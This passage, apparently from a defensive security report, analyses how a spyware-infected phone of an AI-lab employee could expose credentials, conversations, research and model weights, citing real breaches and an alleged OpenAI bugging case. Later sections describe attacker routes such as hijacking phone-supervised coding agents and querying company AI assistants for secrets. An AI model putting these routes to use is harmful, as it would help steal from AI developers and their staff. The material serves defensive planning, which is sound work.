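NSO told the newspaper that it didn't provide or market hacking or mass-collection capabilities for cloud services. Gizmodo Australia pointed out that NSO could still have developed the feature. NSO's statement to the news agency AFP, carried in The Star's *Israel spyware firm can mine data from social media* (2019), was firmer and denied that its products provided the access described in the article. Google and Amazon said they had found no evidence of a breach. They might not find any even if accounts had been accessed, because requests with valid tokens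 can look like the customer's own.

The journalist Zack Whittaker, quoted in Pixel Envy's *NSO Group Spyware Can Exfiltrate Individual Users’ Cloud-Stored Data*, warned that sales pitches exaggerate. Pixel Envy also doubted that copied keys would open everything in iCloud, given Apple's layers of encryption. But NSO's internal documents offer customers collection from cloud accounts, so the report probably describes something NSO did sell, even if it worked on fewer services than the pitch suggested. Microsoft advised people who suspected a compromised phone to use short-lived tokens.

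### Passkeys and security keys

Whether an implant can copy a passkey depends on the type.

A synced passkey has to be exportable because the owner's other devices need copies. NIST lists the theft of exportable keys, from a device or from the cloud service that syncs them, as a known threat. An implant that reads the keychain may therefore be able to take synced passkeys and use them elsewhere. QuaDream's spyware could take keychain entries, but Citizen Lab doesn't mention passkeys among them. The attacks Citizen Lab dated to 2021 were on iOS 14, before Apple introduced passkeys.

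A device-bound passkey can stay in hardware that the operating system can't read. That hardware signs the service's challenge without releasing the key. NIST requires non-exportable keys to be kept in an isolated environment protected by hardware, or in a separate processor with a controlled connection to the main one. Intercede, which sells sign-in products, writes in its post *NIST SP 800-63-4* that Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in iPhones, can now meet NIST's highest level if the keys are non-exportable.

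An attacker who controls iOS can therefore request answers from such a chip but cannot take the key. If the chip requires a fingerprint or face first, the attacker also needs the owner to provide it unwittingly. One of NIST's examples is malicious code that makes a person sign in to something other than what they intended. NIST also notes that a phone's front camera may capture the owner's face while they are doing something else, so face recognition needs a separate tap or button press to show intent.

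A separate security key is the strongest of these methods against a phone implant, as long as the owner doesn't use it with the phone. NIST warns that malicious code on a device can use a connected key to sign a remote attacker in. One touch should approve only one request, but a single successful sign-in gives the attacker a session token. An employee who uses the key only with a managed laptop avoids this risk from the phone.

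Device checks also depend on secrets, often a certificate and a matching private key, and TriangleDB copied both kinds of item from the keychain. If a company keeps its registered phones' keys in ordinary storage, an attacker may be able to make another machine look like one of those phones, but keeping the keys in secure hardware prevents this.

### How the methods compare

For an attacker who has full control of the phone, the methods differ as follows.

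| Secret | Can an implant copy it? | Does it work from another machine? | When does it expire? | What blocks it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes | Yes | When someone changes it | A second proof kept off the phone, or a device check |
| Texted code | Yes | Yes, once | Within 10 minutes under NIST's rules | A device check, or a service that refuses texted codes |
| Code from an app | Yes | Yes, once | Usually within a minute or two | A device check, or a security key instead of codes |
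| Seed behind the app's codes | Often, depending on the app | Yes | When the service issues a new seed | A device check, or a separate device that generates the codes |
| Push approval | No, but an implant may approve on the phone | It approves a sign-in started elsewhere | Within 10 minutes under NIST's rules | A device check; a fingerprint or PIN makes it harder |
| Session token | Yes | Yes, unless tied to the device | After hours, or months in some apps | Tying the token to a key in hardware |
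| Synced passkey | Possibly | Yes, if copied | When someone removes it from the account | A device check, or a rule that allows only device-bound keys |
| Device-bound passkey on the phone | No, if secure hardware holds it | No, but an implant may use it on the phone | When someone removes it from the account | A fingerprint or face check, and limits on what phones can open |
| Separate security key | No | No | When someone removes it from the account | The touch, and never using the key with the phone |

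NIST's highest authentication level fits this threat well because it requires a non-exportable key and an explicit action by the user at each sign-in, and it bars synced passkeys. The middle level allows a password with a code from an app, and an implant may be able to copy both from the same phone. A company could therefore meet the middle level and still have little protection against an infected phone.

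The 2025 edition, which replaced one from 2020, also encourages organizations to use passkeys and security keys. Services at the middle level must offer at least one phishing-resistant method, and US federal agencies must require their staff to use one. Private companies can choose whether to follow the standard.

Passkeys are a standard feature of phones and computers in 2026, but an account that has one may still accept a password. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, for example, turns off password sign-in only for ChatGPT users who choose the setting. If a service still accepts an older method, an attacker can ignore the passkey. To get the full benefit of passkeys, a company has to remove the weaker methods, including those it offers to people who have lost their keys.

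### Breaches that began on personal devices and accounts

Three breaches show what happens when work secrets end up somewhere the company doesn't control. In each, the attackers had to turn one employee's secrets into access to a company's systems, as someone with a phone implant would. None of the breaches involved a zero-click implant, and the only infected personal device that investigators confirmed was a home computer.

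In 2022, an attacker stole a copy of customer backups from LastPass, a password manager company. *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the theft. The attacker first got into a developer's company laptop and took source code that contained an encrypted key to the backups. Only four senior employees had the key needed to decrypt it, and they kept that key in their work password vaults.

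An attacker then broke into the home computer of one of those four engineers through an outdated version of Plex, a program for streaming films, and recorded the engineer's master password. LastPass also required a second proof of identity, but the attacker had stolen a cookie that marked the computer as trusted, which let the attacker skip that step. The engineer's vault contained the remaining keys, and the attacker used them to download the backups over the following weeks.

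The main failure was an exception to the device check. Staff could reach the internal network remotely only from a company laptop, but they could open their work vaults in a browser on any computer. According to a LastPass statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the attacker targeted one of the four engineers because of the controls protecting the company's data centers. That explanation makes LastPass look good, but it fits the order of events.

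LastPass also replaced some of the keys too soon. It issued new access keys for its cloud storage between 16 and 18 August, after the first intrusion, but the attacker, still unnoticed, exported the contents of the engineer's vault on 20 August. The stolen backups included the email addresses of about 1.6 million UK customers, as well as password vaults. Only the customers had the decryption keys for the passwords in those vaults, and the ICO found no evidence that the attacker had decrypted them.

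Retool, whose software companies use to build internal apps, has described its own 2023 breach. An employee entered their sign-in details on a fake page. The attacker then phoned the employee, imitating a colleague's voice according to Retool, and obtained one more code. The attacker used that code to register their own device on the employee's account at Okta, the company that ran Retool's sign-in page, and from there got into the employee's Google account.

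That account contained synced copies of the employee's seeds. TechTarget reports that Google had added syncing to its code app in April 2023 because customers worried about losing their phones. Retool used one-time codes for its sign-in page, its private network and its internal tools, so the attacker could now pass all three with secrets from one account. The attacker took over 27 customers' accounts, all in the cryptocurrency industry.

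Retool blames much of the damage on Google, but its own decision to rely on codes throughout mattered just as much. It now recommends security keys because an employee can't read one out over the phone. Customers who ran Retool on their own servers lost nothing, because those installations didn't rely on Retool's cloud.

Okta had its own breach that autumn. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, traces it to an employee who had signed in to a personal Google profile in a company laptop's browser. The browser saved a support account's username and password to that profile. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, thinks the attacker most likely got these credentials by compromising the employee's personal Google account or a personal device.

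The attacker used that password to open support files from 134 customers. Some were recordings of browser traffic that contained session tokens, which the attacker used to take over sessions at five customers. Okta missed the downloads for 14 days because its support system recorded them as a different type of event from the one investigators were searching for. Krebs on Security (2023) later reported that the attacker had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all users of the support system.

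*Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that the attacker didn't reach Okta's main sign-in service, which was separate from the support system. Okta afterwards blocked personal Google profiles on its laptops and introduced an option that makes administrators sign in again when their network changes. That option should stop an attacker who copies a token to another country, but not one who uses the session on the employee's own phone.

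These cases support the access view in one respect. A work password can end up on a personal phone even if the employee never typed it there, because the browser or password manager on their laptop may sync it. The cases also show that barriers limit the damage even at companies that made serious mistakes, since LastPass's encryption, Retool's separate installations and Okta's separate systems all held. In each case, the attacker got in through something the stronger controls didn't cover.

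### A worked example

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer has a personal phone with the company's chat app, an app that generates sign-in codes, and a password manager that contains their work password. They work on a managed laptop and use their security key only on that laptop. The company's sign-in page requires the password, the security key and a registered laptop, but staff may use chat on their own phones. The researcher uses the code app to sign in to a supplier's project-planning site, which accepts a password and a code.

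An attacker infects the phone and copies everything on it that can be copied, including the seeds in the code app.

| Target | From the attacker's own computer | Through the infected phone |
|---|---|---|
| Company sign-in page | No, because the attacker lacks the security key and a registered laptop | No, for the same reasons |
| Work chat | Yes, while the copied token is valid, unless it is tied to the phone | Yes |
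| Documents linked in chat | Only if the chat token also opens them | Only those the company lets phones open |
| Supplier's planning site | Yes, with the password and a code made from the seed | Yes |
| Personal email and cloud storage | Probably, with copied passwords, codes or tokens | Yes, if the phone is signed in |
| Files stored only on the laptop | No | No |

The attacker has the work password but can't use it. They can still read the chat and see the supplier's copy of the project plan, which may be what they wanted. The supplier's site is the easiest to overlook, because the AI developer doesn't control how people sign in to it.

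Suppose the researcher restarts the phone at six that evening and the attacker doesn't return. The attacker immediately loses everything in the right-hand column. Any texted codes expire within minutes, and sessions with a 24-hour limit end by six the next day. The copied chat token may last for weeks. The password and seed for the planning site keep working until someone replaces them, which nobody will do if the infection goes unnoticed.

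Small changes in company policy would greatly affect what the attacker could do. If the sign-in page accepted a code from the app whenever an employee forgot their security key, only the device check would keep the attacker out. If it also made an exception to the device check, the attacker could sign in from anywhere. But tying the chat token to hardware in the phone would force the attacker to keep the implant running to read new messages.

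Account recovery needs the same care. If the help desk will register a replacement security key after a phone call and a code from the app, the attacker can request a key that way. Retool's attacker similarly used a single code to register a new device. It is safer to give each employee a spare key in advance and have them collect any further replacement in person.

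## What a phone reveals about people, plans and research

An attacker who can't get past a company's sign-in page may still hear and read what its staff tell each other. Some of that isn't in the company's files. A code repository contains the training method a team settled on, while the team's conversations also cover the methods it dropped, results nobody trusts yet and colleagues who are about to resign.

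### Research and plans

In one sentence over lunch, a researcher can give away a technical fact that an attacker with a research team can use immediately. Suppose a rival lab is considering five fixes for an unstable training run, only one of them works, and each costs $2 million to test. Testing them in random order until one works takes three tests on average. If the lab learns that two of the five have already failed elsewhere, the average falls to two, which saves $2 million. If it learns which one worked, it needs only one test to confirm this and saves $4 million.

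A method that fails at one company may work at another with different data, so a rival can't always rule out a method because it failed elsewhere. But companies rarely publish their failures, so a rival has few ways to learn about them other than a compromised phone.

Some ideas are also short enough to overhear in full. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The basic idea fits in a sentence, although making it work took far more. A thief who obtained the technique before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, although the theft wouldn't have given them a model to run.

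Plans lose their value sooner. A competitor who knows a release date can bring its own launch forward, but the date is worthless once the product is out.

### Information about people

Information about staff rarely contains research, but it can show an attacker whom to approach and how. A message to a friend about a missed promotion or an unpaid mortgage suggests the sender might accept money. A secret affair, or a parent living in a country whose security service could threaten that parent, gives an attacker a way to apply pressure.

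Chats also show who can approve what. If a colleague writes that only one manager can grant access to a computing cluster, an attacker knows whose account to take over or whom to persuade. Months of recordings and messages would also help an attacker imitate people better, because they would have samples of many voices and know which colleagues normally ask each other for favors. Retool said the attacker who phoned its employee had copied a colleague's voice.

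Governments do collect such information. In 2025 the US Department of Justice charged two people with acting as agents of the Chinese government. It alleged that they had gathered intelligence about US Navy personnel and helped efforts to recruit others in the military for China's Ministry of State Security. In an earlier case, *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, the department accused the defendants of passing private information from Twitter users' accounts to representatives of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors in both cases described people collecting the information, but a phone implant could do some of that work from another country.

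| What staff say or write | Who could use it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| A method worked | A lab with chips, data and engineers | Until others find it or something better, which may take weeks or years |
| An experiment failed | A lab considering the same experiment | Until the field moves on |
| A product's release date | Competitors and investors | Until the release |
| Who can approve access | Someone planning a break-in or an impersonation | Until people change jobs |
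| A colleague's debts or grievances | A spy looking for someone to recruit | Until the colleague's situation changes |
| How a person talks and writes | An impostor | Often for years |

### Phones in RAND's framework

In the RAND study, how exposed an insight is depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where it exists and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. For example, a tuning trick that dozens of engineers use every day could leak through any of them. The study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

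RAND's 44 methods of attack fall into nine categories, which range from stolen credentials to armed break-ins. Most of them come from its earlier study of model weights. Six are new, and four of those involve watching or talking to people:

- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation

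The other two additions are leaks by former employees and poisoned training data that makes a model give insights away.

Hacking a phone would combine several methods on RAND's list. The attacker exploits an unknown software flaw, uses the phone for surveillance and eavesdropping, and may then try bribery or extortion based on what they learned. RAND notes that real operations usually combine methods this way. The list also includes seduction and placing job candidates, which are both easier for someone who already knows the target's habits or which team is hiring.

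RAND defines the attackers that its five security levels should stop by their staff, time and budget.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Maximum budget for one operation | Burden on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, working for several days | $1,000 | Minimal |
| 2 | One capable professional, working for several weeks | $10,000 | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, working for several months, or an insider | $1 million | Noticeable |
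| 4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources, working for a year | $10 million | Likely to change how the company works |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with a leading state's resources, working for years | $1 billion | Likely to change how the company works |

Apple estimates that an exploit chain for an up-to-date iPhone costs millions of dollars. Level 4 attackers can afford that but level 3 attackers can't, which fits RAND's decision to keep phones out of sensitive research areas only at level 4 and above.

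The fit is looser than it looks, because a spyware vendor spreads the cost of an exploit chain over many customers, and a criminal group can use a leaked kit such as DarkSword against an employee who puts off updates. RAND also held its workshop in May 2025, almost a year before Calif's researchers, working with an AI model, built a working exploit in six days. A company at level 3 might therefore want to keep phones out of its most sensitive meetings before it can afford the rest of level 4.

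The levels are based on experts' judgment, and RAND describes them as a starting point. RAND doesn't estimate how much damage the theft of any particular insight would do.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The best public evidence that someone wanted to listen in on an AI developer's meetings is the prosecution of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Alfozan denies the charge, and no trial has yet tested the evidence.

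*OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, summarizes the prosecutors' account. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had put it there, concealed in toilet paper, about two days earlier. The recorder's contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no right to enter it or attend meetings there.

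On 5 October, according to the complaint, he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had allegedly left in another room that day and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder.

The first recorder also had a camera and Wi-Fi, according to Uren. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports the allegation that the engineer used his wife's chatbot account to research recording, live listening and encryption.

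Prosecutors also say he looked for information about the company's leaders. He allegedly asked a workplace tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. He also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing cited in a Reuters investigation of OpenAI's security carried by AsiaOne. An attacker could get much of this from the calendar, email and location data on an executive's infected phone.

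Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket with his wife and infant son. OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The Department of Justice, in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), announced one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept speech. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). 凤凰网 gave the maximum penalty as five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

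Much of the argument since then has been about Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting the engineer over WhatsApp for a job on a new AI project. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors also say a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which his wife and son left the country. His lawyer says the official is his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail, an offer the judge compared to a blank check before ordering him held.

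In November prosecutors added that they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. They said that dozens came from meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and that many of these included possible trade secrets (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bugging Case*, 2026). They also said that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). The defense replied that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent.

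On 24 November the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that the complaint doesn't allege spying. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January.

If the charge is true, someone thought recordings of executives' meetings were worth risking a job and prison for. The public evidence doesn't establish that a government asked for them. Uren finds the alleged plot almost comically amateurish, which is weak evidence against a professional intelligence operation.

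Borja (2026), in *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, attributes the OpenAI recordings to the device in the conference room. But OpenAI thinks that device had been there for only about two days when staff found it, and prosecutors say the recordings date from throughout September. Either someone had planted a recorder earlier, or something else made most of the recordings, possibly an ordinary phone lying on a table.

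### An infected phone compared with a planted recorder

While a recorder behind a television picks up everyone who uses one room, an infected phone stays with one person all day, including during the drive home, dinner with a colleague and video calls from the kitchen. RAND warns that AI researchers work in homes, shared offices and conference venues, where physical security is weaker than at headquarters.

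Someone who plants a recorder may have to come back for the recordings. Cameras can record each visit, and the person is close enough for the police to arrest, whereas the operator of a phone implant may be abroad.

The planted recorder has some advantages over a phone implant, though. The one at OpenAI sells for $13.90, while a new exploit chain costs millions. It doesn't end up muffled in a pocket, and it keeps working when an employee restarts their phone or leaves it at their desk. It also records the room regardless of who attends. If a company bans phones from a meeting room but never searches the room, it stops phone implants but not planted recorders.

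OpenAI appears to have found the recorder within days. A search of the room wouldn't reveal an infected phone, which looks like any other.

### How many people know a secret

What an attacker hears depends on how much the phone's owner and their colleagues know. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so staff with access could see details of unrelated projects, five people familiar with its practices told Reuters. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, according to AsiaOne. Staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. After talks with top leaders or the board, some believed that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about those concerns.

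OpenAI replied that it keeps sensitive work in separate repositories, invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organizations in the world. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access. Another said that in August the executive now in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. The account is therefore stronger evidence of how OpenAI worked in the past than of how it works today.

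Such restrictions make it less likely that an attacker who infects a few phones will reach someone who knows a particular result. Suppose an attacker infects the phones of three randomly chosen employees at a company of 1,000. If 500 employees know the result, the chance that at least one of the three knows it is about 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. If only 50 know it, the chance is about 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

A capable attacker would choose the next target by finding out who works on what, and messages on the first infected phone may show this. A company that hides its research but leaves the membership of every project visible in its chat app makes this easy.

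### What recordings leave out

Overheard research is usually incomplete. When an engineer tells a colleague to "use the same settings as last time", an eavesdropper doesn't know which settings those are. People also discuss ideas that turn out to be wrong, and the attacker can't ask which ones they still believe.

The details are hard to rebuild from speech. A training pipeline of 30,000 lines, at ten words a line, would take about 33 hours to read aloud at 150 words a minute, and nobody reads code aloud at work. Small transcription errors can also matter a great deal. For example, the learning rate controls how much a model changes at each training step. If software transcribes "ten to the minus four" as "ten to the minus five", the rate will be ten times too low.

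How much this limits the attacker depends on who they are. Engineers at a close competitor may need only a hint, because they have similar systems and can test what they hear. A criminal group without a research team could do little with the same recording except sell it. Written messages are more precise than speech, and photos of slides can supply numbers that nobody said aloud, so an attacker who collects all three can fill in some of the gaps.

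The volume of recordings used to be a bigger obstacle. A phone that records eight hours a day for 230 working days produces 1,840 hours of sound. If a quarter of that contains conversation, one person listening full time would need more than eleven weeks to hear it. At half a cent a minute, software can transcribe those 460 hours for $138. A language model can then search the text for a project's name, a complaint about a manager or a mention of money trouble. Current models can also flag many of the important technical remarks about AI research, though someone still has to decide which of them to believe.

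These problems affect information about people and plans less. "We've moved the launch to March" and "I can't pay the rent this month" make sense without context, and a few wrong words elsewhere in the transcript don't matter. Live listening is therefore probably more reliable for learning about a company's staff and schedule than about its training methods, though the methods may be worth more.

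### What the defenses cost

The most direct defense is to keep phones away from sensitive conversations. US government agencies discuss their most secret intelligence in specially built rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities, and people normally leave their personal phones outside. An AI developer could do something similar by putting lockers outside a meeting room.

The lockers are cheap, but banning phones from the room is inconvenient. Parents want their child's school to be able to reach them, so the room needs a landline or someone outside who takes messages. Employees who use their phones to sign in need a security key instead. The ban also has to cover smartwatches and other personal devices with microphones. Remote staff are a bigger problem, because a colleague who joins by video from home may have an infected phone next to the laptop's speakers. The company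 has to exclude that colleague, trust them to put the phone in another room, or hold the meeting only when everyone can attend in person.

A phone-free room also protects only what people say inside it. If researchers continue the discussion over coffee with their phones back in their pockets, the attacker can hear a shorter version of it. Banning phones from a few meetings, such as the weekly review of research results, may work better than a general ban that staff soon ignore.

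AI developers have already built enclosed project areas. According to the *Financial Times* report that Constantin relays, OpenAI has "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and it keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab. These barriers reduce the number of people who can overhear or photograph something, but an infected phone still gets in with anyone who is allowed to enter, unless the company also restricts phones.

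The RAND study's central principle is to limit who knows what. It advises companies to reduce the number of places that hold an insight and the number of people who know all of it. This works against an implant even when nobody has detected it.

However, researchers do better work when they know what their colleagues have tried. If a company hides a failed $2 million experiment from its own teams, one of them may spend another $2 million repeating it, which is as much as a competitor might have saved by stealing the result. RAND expects security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights, because restrictions on insights affect people's daily work instead of a few servers. Will DePue, who resigned as an OpenAI researcher in April, wrote that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne.

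At RAND's top two levels, companies may also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication and vet staff to government standards. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help. Researchers whom several companies want to hire may choose an employer with fewer rules.

Rules on work chat are easier to introduce. A company can keep its chat app off personal phones and give managed phones to staff who need the app. An attacker can infect a managed phone too, but the company can require updates and Lockdown Mode and have an investigator examine the phone. If the rule is too inconvenient, staff will set up their own groups on Signal or WhatsApp. Work messages will then be on personal phones anyway, and the company can't delete them after someone leaves.

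Automatic deletion limits how much an attacker can take at once. If a chat app keeps messages for r days and an implant stays on the phone for t days, the attacker gets about r + t days of messages. An attacker who copies everything in one day gets about 1,095 days of messages from a phone with three years of history, but about 30 days, or less than 3% as many, from a phone with a 30-day limit. The limit helps less against an implant that stays for six months, because the attacker still collects about 210 days of messages.

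Deleting messages can also get a company into legal trouble. In February 2026, OpenAI accused Elon Musk's xAI of destroying evidence by directing employees to use messaging tools that erase their contents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026). The accusation came in xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI. A company that expects litigation has to keep relevant messages, so it may need to store them on a guarded server while removing them from phones.

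These rules don't cover what employees tell their friends and families about their own lives. Constantin reports that Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff, and that it has warned investors about job applicants with false identities. Monitoring may reveal that an employee has started copying files, but it can also make staff reluctant to confide in their employer. A company can offset this by offering confidential help with debts and promising that nobody will lose their job for reporting an approach from a stranger. An employee who has already told the company about a debt has less reason to give in to someone who threatens to reveal it.

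## Whether a phone leads on to code, computing clusters and model weights

An infected phone picks up conversations wherever its owner goes, but the model weights and most of the code should be on other computers. To steal them, an attacker has to get from the phone to those computers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts an attack as successful only if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights. Running code on a company device that has no useful permissions doesn't count. By this test, hacking an employee's phone isn't a success until one of the organization's systems, or a colleague, acts on an instruction that comes from the phone.

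### RAND's 38 ways to steal model weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack methods in nine categories. The experts estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. Eight methods were probably beyond the three weaker kinds of attacker but feasible for one or both of the stronger kinds, which have a state's resources.

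The scores assume an average technology company with only basic security, so they overstate the danger to a well-defended one. But RAND thinks its assessments may be too low, because many of the national security experts said most of the best-funded state attacks they knew of never became public.

A phone implant could help with several of the 38 methods, including eavesdropping, using exposed passwords and extortion. None of these yields a copy of the weights by itself, so the attacker would have to combine them with other methods. RAND warns that strong security against one kind of attack doesn't protect a company from the others. A company with a very secure sign-in page can still lose data through a support desk or a supplier.

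### Work apps and approvals on the phone

The attacker starts with the work apps already open on the phone. How much these apps reveal depends on the employee's role and what the company lets phones open. A recruiter's phone might show candidates' files but no training code. A researcher's phone might show chat and email, while the code opens only on a registered laptop.

The attacker can also write to colleagues from the employee's real account. A researcher who would never send a file to a stranger may well send it to a teammate who asks in the usual channel. Role limits don't prevent this if the researcher has access to the file and the company's chat app allows it to be sent. The device check doesn't help either, because the researcher is using a registered laptop. A company can block certain files from leaving the systems where they belong, which protects them even when an employee is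 fooled.

Some staff also use their phones to approve code changes or a colleague's temporary access to a system. An approval shows only that someone in control of the phone tapped a button. This is one reason to require two people for the most sensitive actions, because an attacker with one infected phone can make a request or approve one, but can't do both.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 10 of them can approve each other's requests for access to the weights. If an attacker infects three employees' phones at random, the chance that at least two belong to those 10 people is about one in 3,700. An attacker who learns their names from a chat channel can target two of them directly, and the chance of success then depends only on how hard their phones are to hack. Requiring the approvers to use a security key on a managed laptop removes their phones from the approval process.

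### Support desks

A support desk helps people who can't sign in normally, so it must be able to bypass the normal sign-in. RAND lists exploiting less secure alternatives to the main sign-in system as a separate attack method.

Some support desks treat a call from an employee's registered number as evidence of who is calling, or send a code to that number. These checks show only that the caller controls the phone, and if the phone has an implant, that caller may be the attacker. An attacker who gets a new device registered this way no longer needs the phone.

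If the employee can't come to the desk in person, a manager who knows them can confirm the request from a managed laptop. The company can also wait a day before giving a newly registered device access to research systems, and warn the employee on their laptop during that time. These checks are annoying for someone who really has lost a phone on a business trip, so some companies will make exceptions, any of which an attacker could exploit.

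### AI assistants that search company documents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell assistants that can search a business's documents, email and chat. These assistants normally show employees only what their own accounts can already open, so in principle an attacker who uses one from an infected phone gains no new permissions.

The assistant saves the attacker a lot of work. Suppose an employee's account can open 20,000 documents. Skimming them at two minutes each would take about 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, and opening them all would probably set off an alert. With the assistant, the attacker can ask what the team learned from its last training run and get a short answer with links to the right documents. The attacker doesn't need to know the field well or how the company names its projects.

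An assistant also makes old mistakes in access settings more serious. If someone shared a folder with the whole company three years ago and forgot about it, hardly anyone will find it by browsing, but a search may bring it up at once.

Prosecutors allege that the engineer charged over the recorder at OpenAI used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' travel. If so, OpenAI's staff have an AI assistant that can search for documents, but they may not be able to open it on a personal phone. For customer accounts, the second login factors OpenAI accepts include codes from an app and codes sent by text or WhatsApp, all of which an implant might read.

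These assistants also help the defender, because every question passes through one system that can log it. A question about training data is easy to notice when it comes from someone in the billing team but not when it comes from a researcher, and researchers' phones are the ones an attacker would most like to infect. A company can limit the damage by giving the assistant access to fewer sources when an employee uses it from a phone.

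### Coding agents supervised from a phone

Coding agents may be a more direct route than assistants, because they can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent may work for hours and then stop to ask a question, so engineers like to check on it when they are away from their desks. Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026) reported that OpenAI made its coding agent, Codex, available from phones in May 2026. Anthropic already had a similar feature for its agent, Claude Code.

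The agent usually keeps running on the engineer's computer. Anthropic's *Remote Control* says the session works with files on the user's own machine and the phone app is only a window into it. Anthropic says Claude can send a notification to the phone when it needs a decision. GitHub's *About remote control* describes an equivalent feature for GitHub's Copilot agent that lets the user approve permission requests from a phone. Google's coding agent Jules, launched in 2025, runs in Google's cloud, so users can open it in any browser where they are signed in.

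The companies put conditions on this. As of May, OpenAI's *Remote connections* required a Mac that was awake, online and signed in to the same account and workspace as the phone. Users also needed any multi-factor authentication, company sign-in or passkey that their workspace required, and an administrator might first have to turn the feature on. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* states that Remote Control was off for business customers until an administrator enabled it.

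These conditions keep strangers out, but they protect less against someone who controls a phone that is already set up. In the earlier example, an attacker used a researcher's phone to reach the work chat and a supplier's planning site, but couldn't reach files stored only on the laptop. If the researcher uses the phone to supervise a coding agent on the laptop, the attacker may be able to tell the agent to read those files. The device check doesn't stop this, because the agent is running on a registered laptop.

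Confirmation requests don't help much either if they appear on the infected phone. Axios warned that people who approve agents' actions on a small screen while doing something else may make mistakes. With an implant, an attacker may approve the action instead of the employee. The security company BeyondTrust, quoted by SecurityWeek, describes coding agents as "live execution environments" with access to sensitive credentials, and argues that security teams have to control the agents' identities accordingly.

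An attacker would still face obstacles. The laptop has to be awake and running the agent's program. The agent's permissions may cover only one project. When the employee next looks at the session, they may notice instructions they never gave, and the company may log what the agent does. Restarting the phone may also cut the attacker off.

A company can reduce the risk without banning the feature. It could let staff watch or stop an agent from a phone, but require them to approve risky actions on the laptop by touching the security key. This would make the feature less useful, because an engineer with only a phone would have to reach the laptop before the agent could continue.

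This describes the products the developers sell, and their own staff may work under stricter rules. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published rules on whether employees can supervise agents from personal phones. At least one OpenAI employee had connected Codex to the company's internal code in the summer of 2026, which became known because three outside researchers got in through that connection.

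### From a staff account to OpenAI's code

In September 2026, Hacktron, a small security company, published a route it had found from OpenAI's public help forum to OpenAI's internal code. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) places the three researchers in India. They started with a flaw in the software that the forum used to process uploaded images. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that the image software's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the company behind the forum software hadn't adopted the fix.

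The forum let people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. A separate mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system let Hacktron take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, without any further action on their part (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). Those people included several OpenAI employees, according to The Hacker News (2026). One employee's Codex account was connected to OpenAI's internal code on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code.

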